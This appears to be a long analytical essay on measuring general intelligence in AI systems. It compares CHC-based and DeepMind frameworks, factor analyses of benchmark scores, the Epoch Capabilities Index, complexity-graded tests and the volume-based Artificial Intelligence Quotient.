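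Percentiles are easier to interpret than raw scores. A system that gets 70% of the answers right might beat nearly everyone on a hard test and hardly anyone on an easy one. But above the human range, a system slightly better than the best person in the sample gets the same percentile as one that is far better.

Profiles can also mislead. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match the capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only about 9% of people would be below the median on all ten, so a system just above the median on each faculty would beat only those people on every one.

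So far the framework is a plan, and the paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they were working with academics to build the missing tests. *A Definition of AGI* has rougher pass marks but uses them to score two real models.

### Where the two lists disagree

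Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI Score but isn't among DeepMind's faculties. Burnell and colleagues leave it out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They accept that speed matters, since a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time, and they want researchers to measure it separately. Removing speed from the AGI Score and rescaling the other nine domains would give GPT-5 a score of 54 out of 90, or 60%.

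DeepMind counts metacognition as a full faculty, which includes judging how likely one's answer is to be right, noticing errors and knowing the limits of one's abilities. The AGI Score has no metacognition domain. Its closest equivalent is the four points for not hallucinating, since a model can avoid making things up by detecting when it lacks the answer.

Social cognition is the other large difference. Hendrycks and colleagues say that interpersonal skills are spread across their domains, with theory of mind under reasoning, empathy under common sense and the recognition of facial emotion under image captioning. DeepMind's version also includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. A system could score 100% on the AGI battery without being tested on negotiation.

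DeepMind also treats attention as a faculty, which departs from CHC theory. *How do we measure attention?* points out that the theory has no broad ability for attention and instead mentions it under reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Brain researchers and test designers have classified mental abilities differently, and neither group has shown that the other is wrong.

A system that can't work out what other people believe, and invents an answer whenever it doesn't know one, could still score 94% on the AGI battery. It would lose two points for theory of mind and four for hallucination if it got full marks on everything else. On DeepMind's profile, it would probably fall well below the median on two of the ten faculties, which Burnell and colleagues would describe as significant cognitive weaknesses. A second system that is excellent at everything but very slow could lose ten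 points or more on the AGI battery and have a nearly perfect DeepMind profile, as long as the tasks had no time limits.

### Whether differences between people are the right guide

CHC theory comes from studying how people differ. If everyone gets ten out of ten on a test, its scores can't correlate with those on any other test, so the test adds nothing to a factor analysis. Factor analysis can therefore miss an ability that everybody has, even if it is essential to intelligence. This is one reason to use more than factor analysis, as DeepMind did.

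Machines can also be better at one ability than at another even when the two go together in people. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when the problems were given in words instead of pictures. They suspect that the models could reason well enough but had trouble seeing the patterns. In CHC theory, induction is a single narrow ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues in effect divided it in two by giving two points to each form of the test. They did not base this division on any study of human differences.

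They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that tests of on-the-spot reasoning, which strongly predict how people do on other mental tests, may not do the same for AI systems. They therefore count on-the-spot reasoning as one ability among ten, not as a strong sign of overall intelligence.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains that two well-supported inferences can't always be chained together, for example because the population changes between them. Good evidence that Raven's matrices measure reasoning in people and good evidence that a model solves them do not together provide evidence that the model reasons well in general.

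Reddy (2025) makes a much stronger claim in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, arguing that CHC theory is fundamentally incompatible with language models. Reddy scored models' answers on four broad abilities both by exact match with the expected answer and by having a language model judge whether they were correct in substance. On general knowledge, all eight models in the results scored 100% by exact match, but the judge gave them between 25% and 62%.

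Reddy calls the identical perfect scores impossible and puts their probability at (1/2⁵⁰)⁸, or about 1 in 10¹²⁰. This calculation assumes that each of the 400 answers has a 50% chance of being right, even when the question is as easy as naming the capital of France. If each answer instead had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, all eight models would get perfect scores about 67% of the time.

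The results also contradict one another. Where exact matching gave 100%, the judge should have too, because an answer that exactly matches the correct one is also correct in substance. The abstract describes exact-match scores on general knowledge as both close to zero and perfect. In the paper's example about Paris, exact matching gives 0 and the judge gives 1, the reverse of the pattern in the results. A scoring error is a much more likely explanation than a deep incompatibility between minds. Reddy is right that a marking rule made for short human answers can fail a correct long answer. On the quantitative questions, GPT-5 scored 97% with the judge and 28% with exact matching. Testers can fix that problem by changing how they mark.

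### Equal weights

CHC theory doesn't specify how much each ability should count towards a total score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which psychologists developed for other purposes, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a system. A century of research on people supports the theory but not those decisions.

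Hendrycks and colleagues say that they chose equal weights because they wanted to prioritise breadth and don't know which abilities matter most in AI. But with equal weights, the overall score still depends on how the domains are divided. If they had kept long-term memory as one domain, as in McGrew's list of 16, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on it and averaged 61% over nine domains instead of 57% over ten. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but bases half of its generality score on a single sensory and motor domain, so a system that scored zero there could get at most 50%, however well it reasoned.

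GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Weights matter when each system does better in some domains, or when someone interprets a particular total score.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one option among many and that the total score could mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and so would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the profile along with the total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the arithmetic mean with a stricter measure.

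### Minds with a different design

At least 30 of the 100 points depend on pictures, video or sound: all the points for visual and auditory processing, eight for working memory and two for induction. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, earned a university degree and wrote several books, but she would have lost most of those points. A low score on this battery therefore does not prove that someone lacks general intelligence.

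Machines could differ from the human pattern in stranger ways. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a lone creature called a Tine is about as clever as a wolf, but four or five Tines can form a single person, as intelligent as a human, by exchanging thoughts through high-pitched sounds. An AI could have the same design, with one of its four parts storing all the memories. Someone testing its long-term memory has to switch off external tools, and must therefore decide whether the memory part is a tool or part of the system. If it counts as a tool, the AI could lose all ten points for memory storage, although the whole system remembers everything.

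Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of this. They object to "capability contortions," in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness, such as keeping a long transcript in working memory because it can't form lasting memories. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails over days or weeks. They don't require memory to be in any particular place, and suggest that it could be a separate module that keeps adjusting the model. An AI like the Tines could pass if its fourth part counted as such a module.

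The line between a module and a tool is still unclear. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that can write out its reasoning before it answers. This arguably uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic, but the paper doesn't count it as a contortion. If the objection to transcripts is that they fail after a few weeks, a tester could run the test for that long and check whether the system remembers.

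DeepMind's framework is closer to that approach. Burnell and colleagues look at what a system can do rather than how it does it, and they would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that tools can obscure which ability is being tested, since a system that looks up historical events online shows search rather than memory. They also expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to AI, and note that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. Their list includes direct perception of text, which people can only read by eye or by touch.

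Hendrycks and colleagues start from human abilities because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues treat human capabilities as a key reference point and want to build on decades of research into how people think. Both are good reasons to use these lists to compare a machine with a person. If a system matched educated adults on everything in both lists, it would be hard to deny that it was general in the human sense. A system that fails may be less capable than a person, or it may have a kind of intelligence that the lists don't describe, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

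## Dividing the task space by patterns in machine scores

The ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* come from a theory of human intelligence. Researchers can instead use machine scores to divide the task space, by grouping tests on which the same models do well. If models that are good at mathematics are usually good at coding too, but not at vision, mathematics and coding might belong in one subdomain and vision in another. Researchers who try this mostly find one very large group, and they disagree about why.

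### From a table of scores to components

The analysis starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that easy and hard benchmarks count equally, and then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. These correlations form the correlation matrix.

The next step is principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each rescaled column has a variance of 1, so the variances of *K* benchmarks add up to *K*, as do the variances of the components. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of *r*, the first component has a variance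 of 1 + (*K* − 1)*r* and each of the others has a variance of 1 − *r*. For example, if five benchmarks all correlate at 0.875, the first component has a variance of 4.5, or 90% of the total, and the other four have variances of 0.125 each.

The analyst then must decide how many components to keep. An old rule keeps any component with a variance above 1, because it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does, but components of random numbers often pass that test when the table is small. In parallel analysis, which is stricter, the analyst shuffles each column separately thousands of times to destroy any relation between the benchmarks. A component is kept only if its variance is larger than that of the corresponding component in 95% of the shuffled tables.

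Krakauer used this method on 39 language models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks. Only 246 of the 546 model-benchmark pairs have a score, which is 45%, although Krakauer gives 42%. The early models came out before some of the benchmarks existed, and developers rarely report scores on the older benchmarks for new models.

Nineteen of the models had scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores. Its variance was 4.50, above the parallel analysis threshold of 2.06. The second component's variance was only 0.35, below its threshold of 1.48, so parallel analysis supports keeping only the first.

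### Scores that rise with release date

A large first component doesn't require any connection between the skills. Here are four imaginary models, with scores out of 100:

| | Released | Translation | Reading X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2022 | 25 | 18 |
| Model B | 2023 | 35 | 46 |
| Model C | 2024 | 55 | 54 |
| Model D | 2025 | 85 | 82 |

Suppose the two skills have nothing in common, and developers improve each one every year through separate work. The scores still correlate at 0.96, and the first component accounts for 98% of the variance. To remove the effect of time, we can fit a straight line to each column, which gives 20, 40, 60 and 80 for both, and keep only the differences from that line. These are +5, −5, −5 and +5 for translation and −2, +6, −6 and +2 for X-rays, and their correlation is exactly 0.

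Krakauer made the same correction to the real scores. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, with the lowest figure on GSM8K and the highest on GPQA Diamond. After the correction, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations were still positive and the component still passed parallel analysis. So even among models released at about the same time, those that do better on one of these benchmarks tend to do better on the others.

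It's hard to know whether 77% is too high or too low. The correction for release date may remove too little, because companies often release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one is usually better at nearly everything. But if each generation of models really has more general ability than the last, the correction removes too much, because it takes out some of the ability the analysis is supposed to find.

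Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024. On four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond, the first component's share was 79% in the earliest period (three models), 92% from March 2023 to March 2024 (eight models), 80% from April to September 2024 (seven models) and 64% after that (four models). He attributes the decline to developers moving away from a shared approach of using larger models and more data, towards tools, specialised training and models that reason at length before answering.

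The 64% is very weak evidence because, with only four models, the first component of four columns of random numbers would explain about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer calls the result descriptive and notes that parallel analysis can't be applied to it.

The fall from 92% to 80% involves more models, but it may only mean that the later models were more alike, since the later period lasted six months and the earlier one 13. Suppose that each benchmark score is the sum of a general ability with a variance of 9 and an unrelated part with a variance of 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.9, and the first of four components accounts for 92.5% of the variance. If the variance of general ability among the models drops to 3, the correlation falls to 0.75 and the first component's share to 81%. That is about the fall Krakauer found, even though the way the skills relate to each other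 has not changed.

Solved benchmarks have a similar effect. In the five-benchmark version of the comparison, the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the same two periods, leaving less room for the best models to differ.

### Larger collections of models

Nineteen models is a small sample. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model, and removed those with similar scores or similar names because many were near-copies. The published version of the study uses scores from March 2024. The 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

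That is lower than Krakauer's 90%, but much of the gap comes from the method. Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis, which separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one, while a principal component mixes the two. With an average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests, a first principal component would account for at least 75% of the variance.

Ilić and Gignac also tried to sort the tests into four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. This model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. The correlations suggest that the tests were grouped poorly. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, was classed as reasoning, along with a set of elementary mathematics problems. It correlated at only 0.45 with those problems, but at 0.95 with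 WinoGrande, which was classed as reading. Ilić and Gignac's final model had the general factor and one smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, avoided missing scores by running every test themselves. Their dataset, WILD, has the answers of 65 models from 26 organisations to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks. One component accounts for almost 70% of the variance, and parallel analysis supports keeping up to three. The dataset leaves out models that reason at length, the models that Krakauer thinks weakened the general factor.

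They also tested whether a few answers can predict a model's scores on other tasks, which is more useful to know than the size of a component. From a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, their method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. With 16 questions, a version with one ability did about as well as the version with three, but with 128 questions the three-ability version was more accurate on every task. The method relied on 55 other models' scores on the 112 tasks, so the result is good evidence about new models on familiar tasks but much weaker evidence about new kinds of task.

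A single large component is compatible with several different structures. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six of them, using the answers of more than 4,000 models to questions from six benchmarks. They measured how far each structure's correlations were from the observed ones, and how well it predicted answers that they had set aside. Lower is better in both columns:

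| Structure | Misfit to the correlations | Average error on unseen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| A general ability that acts through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| A general ability plus six correlated narrower ones | 0.04 | 0.32 |

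The last structure is the most flexible and fits the correlations best, but it predicts new answers badly, a sign that it fitted noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer a general ability plus six unrelated ones. I would not put much weight on the ranking, because the preferred structure's lead in prediction over six unrelated abilities alone is only 0.01. The case against unrelated abilities alone therefore comes mostly from their poor fit to the correlations.

 

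Benchmark names were a poor guide to the narrower abilities. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well. When they re-ranked the models by general ability alone, only one model from the top 1% of the original leaderboard stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. A general factor can therefore be strong across thousands of models and still leave the order of the best few uncertain.

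### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, which is high if its questions are all about equally hard. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

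A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 150 and the slope is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 27% and one with a capability of 160 should score 73%.

This makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose that three benchmarks all have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one and 12% on the medium one, so the medium one is 20 points harder. A newer model scores 50% on the medium one and 12% on the hard one, so the hard one is another 20 points harder. A third model that was tested only on the hard one and scores 50% is therefore 40 points above the old model.

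Real scores never agree this neatly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that give the smallest total prediction error. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill 19% of the complete table. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, scores 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

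The index is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues chose this assumption for simplicity and write that it is "of course not the case." The index still works fairly well, with predictions that accounted for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. However, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

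The choice of benchmarks also sets implicit weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, and that their collection probably favours mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI listed 41 benchmarks in the collection in June 2026, and Mantell and Stewart reported seven additions in July. New benchmarks can change the estimated difficulty of the old ones, so a model's index can change even if nobody retests the model.

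### What remains after the first component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a search for a second component in the data behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was on the borderline of passing parallel analysis. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively bad at video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

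Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, so a borderline component could partly reflect those estimates. But the component does fit Anthropic's known work at the time on coding and other multi-step tasks.

After removing the first component, Krakauer found a different division, in which competition mathematics went with graduate-level science and school arithmetic went with programming. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs between skills. However, removing the first component produces negative correlations by itself, because a model that scores above its overall level on one benchmark must score below it on others. For five benchmarks that all correlate equally, the remaining correlations are exactly −0.25 even without any trade-off. The particular benchmark pairings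 could still be meaningful, but they come from 19 models and a second component that failed parallel analysis.

These studies don't provide a list of subdomains to replace the ten human ones, because only their first components look alike. The smaller components separate knowledge and reading in one study, advanced reasoning in another, and one company's priorities in a third. Grouping benchmarks by subject doesn't help much either. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

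### Machines have no natural population

A correlation describes a particular group. There is no standard population of machines, so researchers who include different models can get different results. Suppose we add two specialised systems to the four imaginary models above. One scores 95 on translation and 0 on X-rays, and the other scores 0 and 95. The original four models' scores stay the same, but the correlation between the two skills drops from 0.96 to −0.38.

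None of these studies includes specialised systems such as the Go program AlphaGo. The models they do include are far from independent. Hardy and colleagues warn that many entries on their leaderboard are modified versions of a small number of base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less evidence than 4,000 separately built systems would. Developers also train on overlapping collections of internet text. If a collection is rich in both law and medicine, every model trained on it will tend to do well on both, whether or not the two subjects require a common ability.

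Within language models, though, the result is quite robust. Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis with 1,599 and 2,415 models and got very similar results. Krakauer reports that adding a single model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees. The weights before and after were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.994, although Krakauer argues that the rotation changed what general intelligence means for these systems. The population objection is a good reason not to extend the general factor to machines of every kind, but it casts less doubt on whether recent language models have had one. However, none of these samples includes the leading models of late 2026.

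### One ability or many skills

Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. The four imaginary models come from the contingent world. Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for that world, because Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

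Godfrey Thomson's sampling explanation, that any two tests share some basic processes, suggests something in between. On this explanation, the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found would require each test to use nearly three-quarters of a model's basic skills. All 12 of their tests consist of written questions and 11 are multiple choice, so that much overlap is plausible. Krakauer mentions another possibility, mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other develop.

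Factor analysis can't show which explanation is right, because all of them can produce the same correlation matrix. But they predict different effects when, for example, a developer trains a model only on coding. The model's translation should also improve in the deep world but not in the contingent world. On the sampling explanation, it should improve to the extent that coding and translation use the same skills. A battery's total would also predict performance on untested tasks much more reliably in the deep world. In the contingent world, it would do so only while developers kept working on those tasks too.

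Epoch suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual, with no examples in the training data, and checking whether it correlates with the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

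## Ordering tests by difficulty and by distance from one another

A tester can measure how hard a question is for people by counting how many get it wrong. For machines, that count depends on which ones take the test, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that difficulty should come from a theory of the task itself. They suggest that a test's loading on the g factor should also come from theory. A tester with such a theory could order tasks by difficulty before any machine had tried them.

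### Puzzles graded by the length of a program

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado devised the C-test, in which the test-taker continues a series of letters. The puzzles resemble those in ordinary IQ tests, but they are graded with a measure based on Kolmogorov complexity. The difficulty *k* of a puzzle is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates the series. The series a, d, g, j takes a very short program, which moves forward three letters each time. The series b, y, d, x, f, w takes more instructions because the program has to keep track of two places in the alphabet, one moving forward and one moving back.

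The C-test's puzzles had difficulties from 7 to 14. The designers found puzzles below 7 trivial and those above 14 a real challenge. When they gave the C-test and some IQ tests to the same people, the results correlated strongly. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call this an amateur experiment and note that results on many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. Still, the designers had found a formula for difficulty that didn't depend on anyone's score, and the test based on it seemed to work on people.

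Then Sanghi and Dowe's small Perl program scored slightly better than people on the C-test and solved some of the puzzles with a high *k*. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call this a "fatal torpedo" for their research plan, although they still think the mathematical theory behind the test is sound. The formula measures how much a solver must work out from scratch, but a student had already done much of that work for the Perl program.

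### Difficulty as the cost of a search

In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) defines the difficulty of a task as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable policy, or rule for how to act. The count includes trying out policies that fail and checking the one that succeeds.

In one of the paper's examples, researchers showed Talon, a bottlenose dolphin in the Florida Keys, two boards with different numbers of dots and gave a reward for choosing the board with fewer. The task's difficulty depends on how many mistakes the tester tolerates. If half the answers can be wrong, always choosing the left board works, and a search would find that policy almost at once. If only one answer in ten can be wrong, choosing the board with less paint might work if the dots are all about the same size. If the dots vary a lot in size, the policy has to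 do something like counting, which takes a longer program.

The calculation builds on Leonid Levin's method of searching through programs, which gives less time to longer ones. It finds a program of *L* bits that runs for *s* steps after a total of about 2ᴸ × *s* steps. Many tasks involve chance, so a bad policy can succeed once by luck, and Hernández-Orallo also counts the number of trials *n* needed to check a policy. Taking logarithms to base 2,

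difficulty ≈ *L* + log₂ *s* + log₂ *n*.

A 20-bit policy that needs 1,024 steps to run and 32 trials to check would give a difficulty of 20 + 10 + 5 = 35, whoever takes the test. Difficulty is different from how long the finished policy takes to do its job. A sorting program may need hours to sort a very long list and still be short and easy to find.

A single question has no difficulty of this kind, because a policy could store the answer. We can call 30 + 0 an easy sum only because it belongs to a large set of sums, and a tester can check which policies for the whole set would solve this sum and how much computation they would need.

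The difficulty of a combined task depends on whether the system gets separate feedback on each part. Suppose two unrelated skills each need a 20-bit policy, and ignore the time for running and checking. If the system gets a separate mark for each skill, it can search for one policy at a time. This takes about 2 × 2²⁰ = 2²¹ steps, or two million, so the difficulty is 21. If it gets a single mark for doing both correctly, it has to find a 40-bit policy, which takes about 2⁴⁰ steps, or a trillion, so the difficulty is 40. Hernández-Orallo also warns that adding up results from different tasks may be meaningless unless the tester has set standards that make the tasks similarly difficult.

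If the two skills overlap, a policy for both might need only 25 bits instead of 40. This suggests measuring the distance between tasks by how much harder it is to learn both than to learn one. But searching through all possible programs is far too slow for realistic tasks, so calculating actual values requires a substitute.

### The Artificial Intelligence Quotient

Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, use small neural networks as the substitute. They place each test in a space, with harder tests further from the origin and unrelated tests in different directions. A system's score is a volume in this space. This measure is different from Legg and Veness's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient.

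To measure a test's complexity, they train many networks of random sizes on it and record how well each one does. They divide the range of performance into 30 bands and find the smallest network in each band, filling any empty bands with estimates. The complexity of test μ is the area under the resulting curve:

*C*(μ) = ∫ (size of the smallest network with performance *V* on μ) d*V*.

For example, if a network of size 10 can reach any performance up to 0.5, and performance above that, up to 1, requires a network of size 50, the complexity is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30.

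Pereyda and Holder compare this measure with entropy, an estimate of how much information a data set contains. The two agree fairly well on five data sets, although the calculation for a data set with 100 classes adds 3.32 bits for the labels, the correct figure for ten classes, instead of 6.64. In later experiments the two measures disagree, and Pereyda and Holder conclude that entropy is the worse one. If they are right, the earlier agreement is only weak evidence for this measure. Tests whose relative difficulty is already known provide better evidence. The complexity rises when a network has to tell more classes of photograph apart, and stays the same when the data set contains several copies of every image.

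To measure how dissimilar two tests are, Pereyda and Holder train networks on mixtures of them. If the tests don't interfere with each other, a network's performance on a mixture should be the weighted average of its performance on each test alone. The dissimilarity is the average gap between this prediction and the actual result, as the proportion *p* of the first test goes from 0 to 1:

*DS* = ∫ |*V*mix(*p*) − [*p* *V*₁ + (1 − *p*) *V*₂]| d*p*.

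Suppose a network scores 0.9 on one test and 0.7 on another. It should score 0.8 on an equal mixture of the two, so if it scores 0.74, the gap at that mixture is 0.06. The measured dissimilarity between MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, was 0.018, about a hundred times the 0.00017 measured between MNIST and itself.

This formula can give odd results. If practice on one test helps with the other, the network does better on the mixture than predicted, but the formula uses only the size of the gap and not its sign, so it rates the two tests as dissimilar. A large enough network might also learn both tests without any loss, which would put them at distance zero even if they had nothing in common.

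Complexity also depends on the networks used. Rearranging the pixels of every photograph in a data set in the same way would not change the test's difficulty for a fully connected network, which treats all pixels alike, but would make it much harder for a convolutional network, which detects patterns among neighbouring pixels. Pereyda and Holder used varied networks to reduce this dependence, and they acknowledge that measuring dissimilarity independently of the learner is still an open problem.

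### What the volume rewards

Each test is then represented as a point in space. Its dissimilarities from the other tests determine its direction from the origin, and its complexity determines its distance. The origin represents a test with no questions. This distance is then multiplied by the system's score on the test, from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.5 moves the point halfway to the origin. The Artificial Intelligence Quotient is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains the origin and all the resulting points.

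Three imaginary tests are at right angles to each other and have complexities of 6, 4 and 3. For a system that scores *a*, *b* and *c* on them, the shape is a triangular pyramid with a volume of (6*a* × 4*b* × 3*c*)/6 = 12*abc*.

| System | First test | Second test | Third test | Average | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Half right everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
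| Fails one test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Weak everywhere | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.012 |

A zero on the third test makes the pyramid flat, so a system with perfect scores on the other two ranks below one with low but nonzero scores on all three. This penalty is severe, but it would be milder if another test also measured part of the third dimension.

Now suppose the testers add an exact copy of the first test. Its point coincides with the old one, so the volume is still 12. In an average over the four tests, the first skill would have half the weight. If a system does worse on the copy than on the original, the lower point falls inside the shape and doesn't change the volume. A developer therefore can't raise a system's score by getting the testers to add more copies of its best test.

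This only works if the analyst calculates the volume in three dimensions. Four tests can span four dimensions, and measurement error might move the copy slightly into the fourth. If it moves by 0.01, the four-dimensional volume is 6 × 4 × 3 × 0.01/24 = 0.03, and doubling the error would double the volume.

Using volume as the score does not protect against a missing dimension. If the testers leave out the third test, the other two form a triangle with an area of (6 × 4)/2 = 12, and the system that failed the third test now has a perfect score. That score happens to be 12 again, although it is now an area, and nobody could tell from it that a test was missing.

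### Six simple tests and a pole on a cart

Pereyda and Holder tried their method on six tests. Four involve classifying images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothes), CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes). In the other two, CartPole2D and CartPole3D, a system moves a cart to keep a pole upright. To give all six tests the same format, they recorded a trained system's actions in the pole-balancing tests and had the networks predict them.

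The distances mostly match intuition. The digit test is close to the clothing test, and the two pole-balancing tests are close to each other. The six tests seem to cover only about two dimensions, which Pereyda and Holder see as a reason to add more diverse tests.

Pereyda and Holder also gave the six tests to networks with nodes removed. For networks with up to 14 nodes, the volume rose roughly linearly with the number of nodes, while average performance followed a curve. They take this as evidence that the volume is the better measure of ability, but that follows only if ability is proportional to the number of nodes, which they haven't shown. With larger one-layer networks the volume fell again, although the average didn't show the same fall. The volume can't shrink unless the result on at least one test gets worse, so its fall may reflect a loss that wasn't visible in the average.

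Another experiment used 16 variants of CartPole3D, with changes such as a heavier cart, a longer pole or wind. Networks with one layer had a volume of almost zero despite a much higher average, presumably because they did well only on variants that were easy or similar to each other. Otherwise, the volume and the average ranked the networks in the same order.

They then compared four systems from other institutions with their own baseline on only three of the variants. A system's result on each variant was its performance divided by the sum of its performance and the baseline's. The baseline had the lowest average of the five systems but ranked higher by volume, possibly just because of how the scores are calculated. Compared with itself, the baseline should get about 0.5 on every variant, and with three tests the volume is proportional to the product of the results, here 0.125. A rival with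 0.7, 0.6 and 0.25 would have a higher average, 0.52, but a product of only 0.105. The change in rank may therefore be poor evidence of how well the baseline generalises.

Most of these tests are trivial for modern AI systems. Pereyda and Holder, who describe their work as a proof of concept, chose them because people already have a good idea of how hard and how similar they are. They leave language models and other large systems to future work, where the cost of training will be a serious problem. With eleven mixtures for each pair of tests, six tests require up to 165 training runs, and a hundred would require 54,450. Pereyda and Holder suggest measuring each test against only a limited number of others, but even then nobody could afford to train a leading model from scratch for every mixture. Researchers would have to measure the distances with smaller networks, and those distances might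 not hold for the large model.

### Rating what a question demands

Reading a question and judging what it requires takes much less work. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) does this with 18 scales that start at 0 and currently go up to "5 or above". Eleven cover general abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume is how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, ten easy additions with a single mark for getting them all right have more volume than one addition but take no more mathematical skill. A system that gets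 95% of additions right would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, using written rubrics with three example questions for each level. To check its ratings, five members of the team rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people on each question, and discussed any large differences. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and anything above 0.7 is good. Another large model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.83. This is good evidence that a model can apply the rubrics as the team intended, but people outside the team might interpret them differently.

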